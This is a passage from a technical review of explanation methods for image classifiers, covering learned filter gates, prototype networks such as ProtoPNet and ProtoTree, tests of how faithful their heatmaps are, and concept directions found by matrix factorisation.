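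Nie and colleagues argue that any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer give almost the same picture. Their evidence is indirect, since they compared the distributions of incoming weights for two randomly picked units. If they are right, this is a problem for VEBI, because most of the features it selects on the full ImageNet come from fully connected layers, though in a different network, VGG-F. Several heatmaps for one prediction could then be nearly identical, even if the units behind them detect different things.

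The reply is more convincing for convolutional filters, especially early ones. The backward pass starts from an activation map that is zero wherever the filter didn't respond, and each position in the map depends on only a limited part of the image, so the heatmap can only highlight areas near where the filter responded. A row in the an8Flower table for random filters from the same layers, visualized in the same way, would have shown how much of the score depends on starting from the right filter.

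VEBI's drawing method is easier to fix than its regression. Oramas and colleagues say they would switch to a better drawing technique if one came along, but that would not fix the regression. Replacing the true labels in $L$ with the network's own class scores would at least make the weights depend on the network's output, so that randomising its last layer would change them. The weights would still measure association, so a filter that merely fires alongside the ones the network uses could still get a large weight.

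## Class-specific subnetworks: filters kept by learned gates

Besides VEBI, the *FICNN* survey credits one other post-hoc method with explaining predictions. This method attaches an adjustable multiplier, called a gate, to every filter. Training closes as many gates as it can while the remaining filters still reproduce the network's score for one class. The gates are therefore fitted to the network's own output, whereas VEBI fits its weights to the true labels. Wang, Su and colleagues published the method in a 2020 journal article, *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*. Wang, Hu and Su had already described the version for classes in a short 2019 preprint, *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*.

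### Training the gates for one class

A gate is a number $\lambda_k$ that multiplies the whole activation map of filter $k$. A gate of 1 leaves the map unchanged, and a gate of 0 turns the filter off. The network's weights stay fixed.

For class $c$, let $f_c(x)$ be the full network's class score on image $x$ and $f_c(x;\lambda)$ the score with the gates in place. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the image belongs to the class. With $p = \sigma(f_c(x))$ and $q = \sigma(f_c(x;\lambda))$, the gates minimise

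$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\big]+\gamma\sum_k|\lambda_k|$$

The first part, the binary cross-entropy, is lowest when $q$ equals $p$ on every image in the training set $D$. The second part penalises open gates, pushing many of them to zero much as VEBI's lasso does with its weights. Because the target $p$ comes from the full network, randomising the last layer would change the gates.

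The preprint sets $\gamma$ to 0.05, so closing a gate from 1 to 0 lowers the gate penalty by 0.05. Suppose the full network's score on the only training image is 2, which makes $p$ 0.88. If closing the gate lowers the score to 1.5, the cross-entropy rises by 0.015 and the gate should close. If the score drops to 1, the cross-entropy rises by 0.067 and the gate should stay open.

Wang and colleagues trained gates for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They made five passes for each class, each using the 1,000 images of that class and 1,000 drawn at random from the other classes. They kept the gates with the lowest loss "below the sparsity level" of 0.5, which presumably means that the gates had to keep fewer than half the filters. They describe the subnetworks as highly compressed and their performance as comparable to the full network's, but the preprint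 gives neither the average share of filters kept nor any accuracy figures.

Similar classes ended up with similar gates. For example, French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog fell into one cluster. Another cluster included airliner, lighthouse and boathouse. These have few parts in common but often appear against open sky or water, so some of the filters kept for a class may well respond to its background.

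### Heatmaps from the subnetwork

When the network labels a new image, the method looks up the gates for that label. In the preprint, the gated network replaces the full one, and any gradient-based heatmap technique can run on it without modification. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas describe the journal version as closer to Grad-CAM, saying that it takes the gradient of the predicted class score with respect to only the filters kept for that class and draws the resulting maps.

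These procedures can give different explanations. In the preprint, closed gates change the activations in every later layer, so the heatmap explains the subnetwork's score. Running the full network forward and restricting only the gradient would explain the full network's score, with some filters left out of the gradient calculation. It is unclear from the survey's description which forward pass the journal version uses.

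The journal version also covers subnetworks for single images. Its abstract defines a critical subnetwork as a group of channels whose removal would severely damage performance, whereas the preprint's method is meant to find filters that are enough on their own. The capped-sum example showed that the filters a network needs can differ from those that are enough.

The preprint measures the gain in heatmap quality by localisation error on the ImageNet validation images. A program thresholds the heatmap and draws a box around what remains. The box is usually counted as wrong, as it is here, if its IoU with a hand-drawn box around the object is below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of errors with the full network and with the subnetwork. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies.

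| Heatmap | AlexNet, full → subnetwork | VGG-16, full → subnetwork | ResNet-50, full → subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 46.11 → 44.80 | 48.01 → 44.21 | 49.20 → 41.64 |
| Deconvolution | 49.61 → 47.00 | 49.87 → 46.85 | 47.26 → 50.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | 43.05 → 42.20 | 41.66 → 40.83 | 47.52 → 40.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.13 → 51.48 | 49.21 → 46.94 | 42.63 → 45.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.01 → 42.71 | 43.05 → 41.05 | 47.60 → 41.85 |
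| SmoothGrad | 48.72 → 47.01 | 53.57 → 47.75 | 52.37 → 51.98 |

The subnetwork lowers the error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by between 0.3 and 7.6 points. The exceptions are deconvolution and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, where it adds 3.1 and 2.5 points. (The preprint labels both ResNet-50 columns "Subnet". The order here assumes that the first is the full network, as it is for the other two.)

The gates usually shift the heatmap onto the object, but the earlier objection to overlap scores also applies here. If the full network recognises airliners partly by the sky, turning off the filters that respond to sky raises the overlap score but hides part of the reason for the label.

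### Gates for a single image

The same group had started with single images. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, trained a new set of gates for every photograph. Their loss compares the full network's probabilities for all classes, $p_i$, with those of the gated network, $q_i$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\sum_i p_i\log q_i+\gamma\sum_k|\lambda_k|$$

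The method starts every gate at 1 and adjusts the gates with 30 steps of gradient descent on the one image. A gate may rise above 1 to compensate for filters whose gates have closed. Among the steps that leave the top label unchanged, the method keeps the gate values from the one with the lowest loss. If there are no such steps, it resets every gate to 1. The method doesn't use the true label, so it can also explain wrong predictions.

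On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 needed an average of 13.5% of its filters, or about 570 of 4,224. Its top-1 accuracy stayed at 70.79% because the method accepts only gates that preserve the predicted label. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-scoring classes, is a more informative check, and it fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler procedures, which removed filters with small weights or weak activations until the predicted label changed, kept about 89% of the filters.

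Wang and colleagues also zeroed the filters with the largest gates in the full network. Removing the top 1% of the selected filters, about six per image, cut top-1 accuracy by 34%. Removing all the selected filters brought it close to zero. The full network therefore relies on many of these filters, though the experiment has no control with random filters, and zeroing 570 random filters would also do a lot of damage.

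Adversarial images are photographs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them, such as a panda photograph that VGG-16 labelled "busby". In the early layers, the gates for these images resembled those for the originals, but in later layers they moved towards the gates typical of the wrong class. The altered photographs still looked the same, so the later gates evidently follow the network's decision more than the visible content.

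### One list per class or a new choice for each image

The 2018 experiments suggest that the network often recognises members of the same class in different ways, which makes a fixed list less effective. When Wang and colleagues clustered the gates for photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side and another showed squatting anglers holding their catch. A third contained awkward cases, including a rotated picture. Across 100 classes, human raters found the gate-based clusters more consistent than clusters based on the network's last pooled activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%.

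*NeuCEPT* (2022) argues that a network can reach the same label by different mechanisms. In one of its examples, a network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd had last-layer activations that grouped the images by digit, although the label didn't require it. A single list of units for "even" would mix the units the network uses for a 2 with those it uses for an 8.

Some filters do matter specifically to particular classes, and *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives better evidence of this than the 2019 preprint. It scores filters by their average effect when added to different combinations of other filters. It found a small number of critical filters for every class, such as a diagonal-stripe filter for zebras. Removing a class's critical filters from the full network reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact.

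To explain a single prediction, choosing filters anew for each image seems better to me in principle, because a list learned from typical tench images may not include the filter that made the network call a particular shoe a tench.

 

With class gates, the image still affects which of the listed filters are highlighted, through the gradients and activations, but it can't add a filter to the list.

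Choosing channels per image also loses less information than choosing them per class, because per-image choices can be averaged into a class list but can't be recovered from it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) computes a mask over channels for each image and then averages the masks of all images in a class. The channel with the highest average is highly class-specific.

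Training gates for a class takes about 10,000 image passes, compared with 30 for a single photograph, so class gates save computation only after some 330 explanations of the same class. They also let a person study a short list of filters once and reuse the descriptions. A set of gates for one image is only a list of channel numbers. As *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* points out, it becomes a local explanation when someone explores those channels and assigns meanings to them.

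In *Extracting Local Reasoning Chains of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) present NeuroChains, which learns sparse scores for filters and whole layers to find a subnetwork that preserves the original network's outputs on a few images from one task. They aim to remove at least 95% of the network and keep the remaining filters unchanged, without retraining. They tested the method on VGG, ResNet and vision transformers. The subnetwork describes what the chosen images have in common, so its explanation of a single prediction depends on which other images the user includes.

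### The same label by a different route

All these methods infer what the full network does from a smaller network that gives the same answer, but the smaller network may reach that answer in a different way.

Suppose that, on a cat photograph, filters for ears and whiskers each have activation 1 and add half their activation to the "cat" score. A third filter has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{ears} - \text{whiskers})$ and adds its full activation. Its activation is 0 on this photograph, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. Closing the gates for ears and whiskers raises the third filter's activation to 1, so the score is still 1. This solution also has a lower penalty on open gates, because it keeps one filter instead of two. The explanation would then consist of a filter that contributed nothing to the original decision.

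Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) that this happens in real networks. They wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm that always removes the least important unit that is still active, and ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When it had cut the network to 10% of its units, about 69% of the remaining units had been inactive in the full network. For the 2018 gates, the figure was about 8%.

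The starting value of the gates matters too. Gates that started at random values between 0 and 1 drifted further from the originally active units than gates that started at 1. The cat example shows a possible reason. As the ear and whisker gates close at the same time, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 1. Gradient descent has to cross that dip if the gates start fully open, but random starting values may already be past it.

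The objection is therefore strong against pruning as a general test of what a network uses, but much weaker against the 2018 gates as originally used. Khakzar and colleagues didn't test class-specific gates, and training against other classes should give those gates some protection. In the example, keeping the third filter would raise the loss, because that filter would also fire on pictures without a cat, where the full network's score is low. The gates could still keep a silent filter with a more selective response.

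To fix this, the researchers choose units by their contribution in the full network. The simpler of their two measures is the absolute value of activation times gradient, which excludes inactive units because their score is zero. To draw a heatmap, they take the gradient through the selected units and hold the others at their original values, since zeroing them could activate units that were inactive. The heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as they should. In a test that deletes the highlighted pixels and retrains the network, the heatmaps did about as well as Grad-CAM.

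### Circuits in newer networks

Recent work usually calls such subnetworks circuits, and some of it selects the connections between units as well as the units. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with components called attention heads and MLP blocks. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Selecting connections makes it possible to keep a component's effect on one later component and drop its effect on another, which a gate on the whole component can't do.

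Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, also avoids setting removed connections to zero. Those connections carry values from a copy of the photograph in which an image generator has painted over the object, such as a zebra, with plausible background. The method tries removing each connection in turn and leaves out those that hardly affect the target class score. The researchers then judge the circuit by classification accuracy, a different measure from the one used to select it. They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. However, each circuit covers a whole class, so the case for choosing per image also applies here.

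In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from a single image and build a separate circuit for each concept. They trace connections from unit to unit, checking how strongly one unit depends on another and whether the two respond to related content. One photograph yielded 20 circuits in ResNet-50. These circuits show how the network assembles the concepts it detects in the photograph, but they don't by themselves show how much each concept contributed to the label.

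*EXP-CAM* (2025) comes closer to explaining the label itself. It links circuits to minimal explanations, the smallest evidence sufficient for a prediction, and searches by matching the classifier's activations. This should be a better safeguard than matching the label alone, because an inactive filter that became active would count as a mismatch.

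## ProtoPNet and its successors: comparison with learned image parts

All the methods so far work out which units matter after the network has been trained, so they can pick units that the network doesn't use. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead designed a network whose decisions depend on units that a person can look at. Their network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs and computes the class scores from those comparisons alone. Birdwatchers similarly identify a clay-coloured sparrow by noting that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one.

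### How ProtoPNet computes a class score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, these layers produce a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The next layer holds the prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, so a ProtoPNet for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, has 2,000.

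For each prototype $p_j$, the network measures the squared distance to the vector $z$ at every position in the grid and turns it into a similarity:

$$s_j(z) = \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, for example, identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The 49 similarities form a map, and the network keeps only the largest, $s_j$. The final layer is a weighted sum:

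$$S_c = \sum_j w_j^c\, s_j$$

This is the formula from the simple design, with similarities in place of average activations, so the product $w_j^c s_j$ is the prototype's exact contribution to the class score.

Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, while the final-layer weights stay at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The loss adds two terms to the classification error. One pulls at least one position in every training image towards a prototype of the right class, and the other pushes all positions away from the prototypes of the wrong classes.

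The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training image of its class. Each prototype is then the network's representation of one region of one training image, so it can be shown as a picture of that region.

The third stage changes only the weights of the final layer. A penalty moves the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay".

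Projection could change the network's predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short way and the winning class has a large enough lead. The guarantee is weak because, with ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9 points even in the best case.

Adding prototypes somewhat reduces accuracy in most networks. On cropped bird photographs, a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34 reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for ResNet-34 without prototypes. With VGG-19, the ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network, reaching 78.0% compared with 75.1%. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

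### A woodpecker's score sheet

Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They show three prototypes for the correct class and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker, with these numbers:

| Class | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third shown | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
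| **Red-bellied, total** | | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First shown | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second shown | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third shown | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | | **16.886** |

The weights are all close to 1, so nearly all of the difference comes from the similarities. The three red-bellied prototypes in the figure contribute 16.9 points, just over half of that class's total, and prototypes not shown contribute the rest.

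Red-bellied leads by 15.9 points. Without the head prototype it would still lead by about 8, so the head alone doesn't decide between these two species. Without all three, it would fall about 1 point behind. (This ignores the small weights between one species' prototypes and the other's score.)

Each row also has a picture, which ProtoPNet makes by enlarging the prototype's 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and overlaying it as a heatmap. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5% of the enlarged map. It makes the prototype's own picture the same way, from the training photograph that supplied the prototype's vector. The viewer sees one box on the new bird and one on the training bird, and reads them as "this looks like that".

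The boxes are less precise than the numbers. Because the threshold is a percentile, every box covers at least 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels, whatever the size of the area that produced the similarity. The vector at each grid position also depends on a much larger area than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, because every convolutional layer takes in neighbouring positions from the layer below. Enlarging the map treats each position as if it described only those 32 by 32 pixels.

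### ProtoTree: a path of yes-or-no comparisons

A full account of one ProtoPNet prediction on CUB has 2,000 comparisons. To shorten it, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, put the prototypes in a binary tree. Each branching point has one prototype, which all the classes below it share. If $z^*$ is the vector in the image's grid that lies closest to prototype $p_n$, the image goes to the right with weight

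$$P_n(\text{right}) = e^{-\|z^*-p_n\|}$$

and to the left with the remaining weight. Right means that the part is present, left that it is absent. Each leaf at the bottom holds a set of class probabilities, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path to it. The prediction is the weighted average over all leaves.

In one of their examples, the path to "scarlet tanager" goes through a red chest (present), a black wing (present) and a black stripe near the eye (absent). Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 2. The image then goes right at the first two nodes with weights 0.90 and 0.74, and left at the third with weight 0.86, which gives the leaf a weight of 0.58. The other leaves share the remaining 0.42.

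This soft tree is no easier to read than ProtoPNet, since every leaf affects the result. But after training, Nauta and colleagues could follow a single path with almost no loss of accuracy. Taking only the leaf with the greatest weight gave the same label as the soft tree on 99.9% of bird photographs. Going right whenever the right branch's weight exceeded 0.5 (a distance below 0.69) gave the same label on 98.7%. Accuracy was 82.2% for both the soft tree and the greatest-weight leaf, and 82.1% for the step-by-step path. The paths had 8.3 comparisons on average and never more than 9.

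The tree also uses far fewer prototypes. A tree nine levels deep starts with 511, and removing leaves whose predictions are spread almost evenly across classes leaves about 202. Projection replaces each remaining prototype with the nearest training vector, which was only 0.002 away on average, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%. That is 3 points above the ProtoPNet figure for ResNet-34, but the tree used a larger network already trained on photographs of plants and animals, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tree itself.

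A path gives the conditions that led to the label and shows where a different answer would have led to a different branch, whereas a score sheet divides the class score into contributions. The absence of a part can also be a reason in a path, but then there is no region to mark in the photograph.

Some of the reasons rely on the background. One path to "white-breasted nuthatch" includes blue sky, along with a white chest and a blue-grey wing. Another part of a decision tree uses a green leaf to tell a grey catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. An explanation should show such shortcuts if the network uses them.

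### Why the survey's answer is "No"

The *FICNN* survey nevertheless marks all these networks "No", and Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas suggest that future work add the ability to explain predictions. For prototype networks, they propose drawing a heatmap of the important regions from the gradients of the network's output with respect to the prototypes.

The "No" is hard to reconcile with their own text. In an earlier passage on ProtoTree, ProtoPShare (which merges similar prototypes from different classes) and an older network with whole-image prototypes, they say the focus "lies on justifying the prediction made by the model". They also note that ProtoPNet can draw a heatmap of its prototypes for each input image, but count this as interpretation feedback.

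Chen and colleagues take the opposite view. They distinguish their network's explanations from post-hoc ones because theirs "are actually used during classification". On this view, the comparison with the prototypes is itself the decision, so no further justification is needed.

The class-swap check helps separate the two positions. The heatmap for the woodpecker-head prototype stays the same whichever class the network predicts, so by itself it only locates a match, like the overlay for the floppy-ear unit. The points do depend on the class, since each one includes the weight for that class. Replacing the final weights with random numbers would change the points but not VEBI's regression weights.

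The gradient the survey proposes is also close to what the score sheet already shows. The class score is a weighted sum of similarities, so its gradient with respect to $s_j$ is $w_j^c$. Multiplying that gradient by the similarity gives the "points" column. The score sheet lacks only the step from the prototype back to the pixels.

ProtoPNet provides explanation feedback if that only requires each unit's contribution to the class score, which it computes exactly. If the feedback must also include a picture that faithfully shows where each contribution came from, ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map may not be good enough.

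*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, gives three grounds for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the formula, but the third is an empirical claim, and most of the criticism concerns it.

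### Similar to the network, different to a person

"This looks like that" suggests that the network and the viewer agree about what looks alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether what the network treats as similar also looks similar to people, and vice versa, using ProtoPNets trained with the original settings.

The "Head on Stomach" experiment started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. The next step was to find faint noise that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, a change too small for people to see. In the reported examples, the network still gave the right label, but the head prototype now matched the stomach best, with a high similarity.

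They tested the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

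These rates undermine the explanations less than they appear to. Counting an attack as successful if one of five attempts works is a lenient standard, and small, carefully chosen noise can fool most image classifiers. The heatmap is also accurate about the network, which does compute a high similarity at the stomach after the attack. The experiment refutes the assumption that patches the network scores as similar must also look alike to a person.

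Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment tests a problem that could arise without an attacker, if the training photographs came from different sources. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in the picture, to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the photographs of the other 100 unchanged. The three networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but between 45% and 50% accurate on the original test photographs.

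The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks. But the score sheet for a compressed photograph still showed plausible bird parts next to similar bird parts, with no indication that compression affected the scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the photograph with its uncompressed version, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and often other prototypes scored highest. A user who saw only the first sheet would have believed that the head's appearance mattered, when much of the similarity came from compression.

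Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, removed most of this shortcut. The ResNet-34 version then scored 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the original one. Similarities still changed between the original and compressed copies of a photograph, but less erratically.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

The pictures may also mark the wrong place. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's similarity depends on pixels outside its box.

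For each test photograph in CUB, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. They then used gradients to change the pixels outside the box so as to lower that similarity as much as possible, leaving the pixels inside unchanged. If the box contained everything the similarity depended on, the similarity would stay the same.

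They measured how far the box moved, calculated as 1 minus the IoU of the old and new boxes, and the share of its similarity that the prototype lost. They also counted how many prototypes from wrong classes overtook it and measured the fall in accuracy.

On average, the strongest prototype in ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 lost 23.7% of its similarity, and 13.5 more prototypes from wrong classes overtook it. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, even though the attack targeted only one prototype in each photograph. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, the strongest prototype lost 28.4% of its similarity, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 78.1%.

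Sacha and colleagues also tried to correct the problem during training. Their method passes each photograph through the network twice, blacking out everything outside one prototype's region the second time, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table shows standard and corrected versions of four prototype networks on CUB. TesNet projects each vector in the grid onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes.

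| Network | Version | Box shift | Similarity lost | Accuracy, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Corrected | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet | Corrected | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | Corrected | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
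| ProtoTree | Standard | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree | Corrected | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

The correction nearly eliminates the loss of similarity in ProtoPNet without reducing its accuracy, so the misplaced boxes are not inherent to the design. It helps ProtoPool much less. The results in the corrected rows are probably slightly too favorable, because Sacha and colleagues chose the best of nine variants for each network using the same test photographs.

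On the birds, masking augmentation alone produced much of the improvement, cutting ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raising its accuracy to 78.6%. On the cars, masking alone cut TesNet's loss of similarity from 1.8% to 0.1% but barely helped ProtoPNet, which needed the two-pass penalty. The penalty increases training time by about 40%.

TesNet did well even without correction, and removing its special loss terms didn't make it less robust. Sacha and colleagues therefore suspect that its similarity function is responsible. This is plausible because ProtoPNet's function is very steep near a perfect match. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, a slight change in the vector that increases the squared distance from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the similarity by about a third, from 6.8 to 4.6.

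ProtoTree's similarity fell only slightly, but it had the largest drop in accuracy. Trees in general may have this weakness, since a small change at one branching point can shift much of the weight to other species.

The benchmark is a pessimistic measure of everyday error because it uses the worst change found outside the box. Ordinary variation in the background is unlikely to have the same effect. The results prove that the box leaves out pixels that matter, but not that it usually marks the wrong part of the bird.

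### Correct arithmetic and doubtful pictures

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, accept that the pictures need testing but defend the reasoning. A prototype network makes its prediction and its explanation in the same computation, so they consider the reasoning correct by design. Only the drawing, which turns a vector into a patch of an image, has no guarantee of faithfulness. (Both also worked on ProtoTree.)

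This is a good reply to Sacha and colleagues, whose benchmark doesn't cast doubt on any number in the score sheet. A better method of drawing the boxes could fix them without changing the network. One candidate is Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a prototype's similarity back through the layers to the pixels instead of enlarging the similarity map.

Nauta and Seifert describe two tests of tracing by other groups. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels from photographs, starting with those that the drawing rated most important, and the similarity fell faster with the traced drawings than with the enlarged maps. Gautam and colleagues added the most relevant pixels to a random image, and the similarity rose faster with the traced drawings. Both results favour tracing and imply that the enlarged maps missed some of the pixels that matter most.

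Such tests need care with prototypes because ProtoPNet keeps only the best match in the photograph. If a prototype represents a car tyre, masking one tyre may change almost nothing because another tyre becomes the best match. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend removing every region with a high similarity to the prototype, not just the highest. They also recommend artificial images with a known answer, like those in an8Flower.

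The reply works less well against the compression experiment. Compression marks cover the whole image, including the bird's head, so a more accurate drawing might still point to the head. The error is in what the similarity score responded to, not where. A user needs to know both to understand a row in the score sheet, and correct arithmetic doesn't establish either.

The simple design behind CAM also gives exact contributions, so being correct by design distinguishes ProtoPNet less than it might seem. In ProtoPNet, however, each unit in the sum is the vector of an identifiable place in a training photograph. If the picture of that place misleads the viewer, ProtoPNet loses much of its advantage over an ordinary last layer.

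One partial remedy is to describe the match as well as locate it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation affect a prototype's similarity. A viewer can then see, for instance, that a match on a red chest depends on its colour and hardly at all on its shape. This approach can only find causes that somebody has thought to include, so compression marks would need their own measurement.

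*PIP-Net* (2023) instead tries to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. During training, the network learns to give the same prototype scores to two altered versions of the same image. The alterations should be differences people would ignore, which could include noise or compression. The weights in the network's final layer are sparse and never negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

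PIP-Net also shows several patches for each prototype instead of one. Nauta and Seifert report that up to 93% of a prototype's ten best-matching patches on CUB showed the same annotated body part. This is good evidence that PIP-Net's prototypes are consistent, but it doesn't test whether the pixels inside each patch produced the match, which Sacha and colleagues measured.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) criticizes the whole family more harshly. It confirms earlier reports of irrelevant prototypes, very long explanations and a gap between human and machine judgments of similarity. It argues that such problems went unnoticed because researchers relied on intuition and attractive pictures.

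A more direct way to make the boxes trustworthy is to limit how much of the photograph each grid position can depend on, so that pixels outside that area can't affect the match. Sacha and colleagues have some indirect evidence that this helps. When they replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, whose positions depend on a smaller area, ProtoPNet's loss of similarity fell from 23.7% to 7.0% without any correction. Its accuracy before the attack also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to attribute that to the smaller area.

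## ICE, CRAFT and ConEx: concepts as directions in a layer

ProtoPNet gets readable units by training a network around them. VEBI and the learned gates work on networks that are already trained, so they have to use the existing filters, each of which may respond to several patterns. Suppose one filter responds to cat ears and roof gables, and another to cat ears and tree bark. Neither detects only ears, but when both respond strongly at the same place, the network has probably detected an ear.

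The unit for "ear" is then a mixture of filters in fixed proportions. If each filter is an axis of a space, the activations at one place in a picture are a point in that space, and the mixture is a direction. A single filter is the direction along its own axis.

A concept doesn't have to line up with a single filter, although the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* suggests that single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do.

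In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which finds a direction from example pictures that people collect for each concept. ACE, from 2019, cuts up the pictures of a class and clusters the activations of the pieces, so it needs no hand-picked examples. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) divides all such methods into two steps: finding the directions and scoring how much each one matters to the class. ICE and CRAFT find the directions by matrix factorisation.

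### Splitting activations into directions and amounts

The matrix $V$ below describes a layer with three filters at four places in one picture. It has a row for each place and a column for each filter. The numbers are invented.

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}6&3&0\\2&1&0\\0&2&6\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}}_{V}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{S}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}}_{P}$$

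Each row of $P$ is a direction. The first mixes filters 1 and 2 in the ratio two to one, and the second mixes filters 2 and 3 in the ratio one to three. $S$ holds the amount of each direction at each place. The first place has 3 of the first direction and none of the second. The last place has 1 of each, which gives $(2,1,0)+(0,1,3)=(2,2,3)$. If the first direction responds to ears and the second to grass, then filter 2 responds to both, and the factorisation has separated its two roles.

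Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds $S$ and $P$ from $V$ alone. The user chooses the number of directions, and neither matrix may contain a negative number. Real activations don't factorise exactly, so the method minimises the squared error:

$$\min_{S\ge 0,\;P\ge 0}\|V-SP\|_F^2$$

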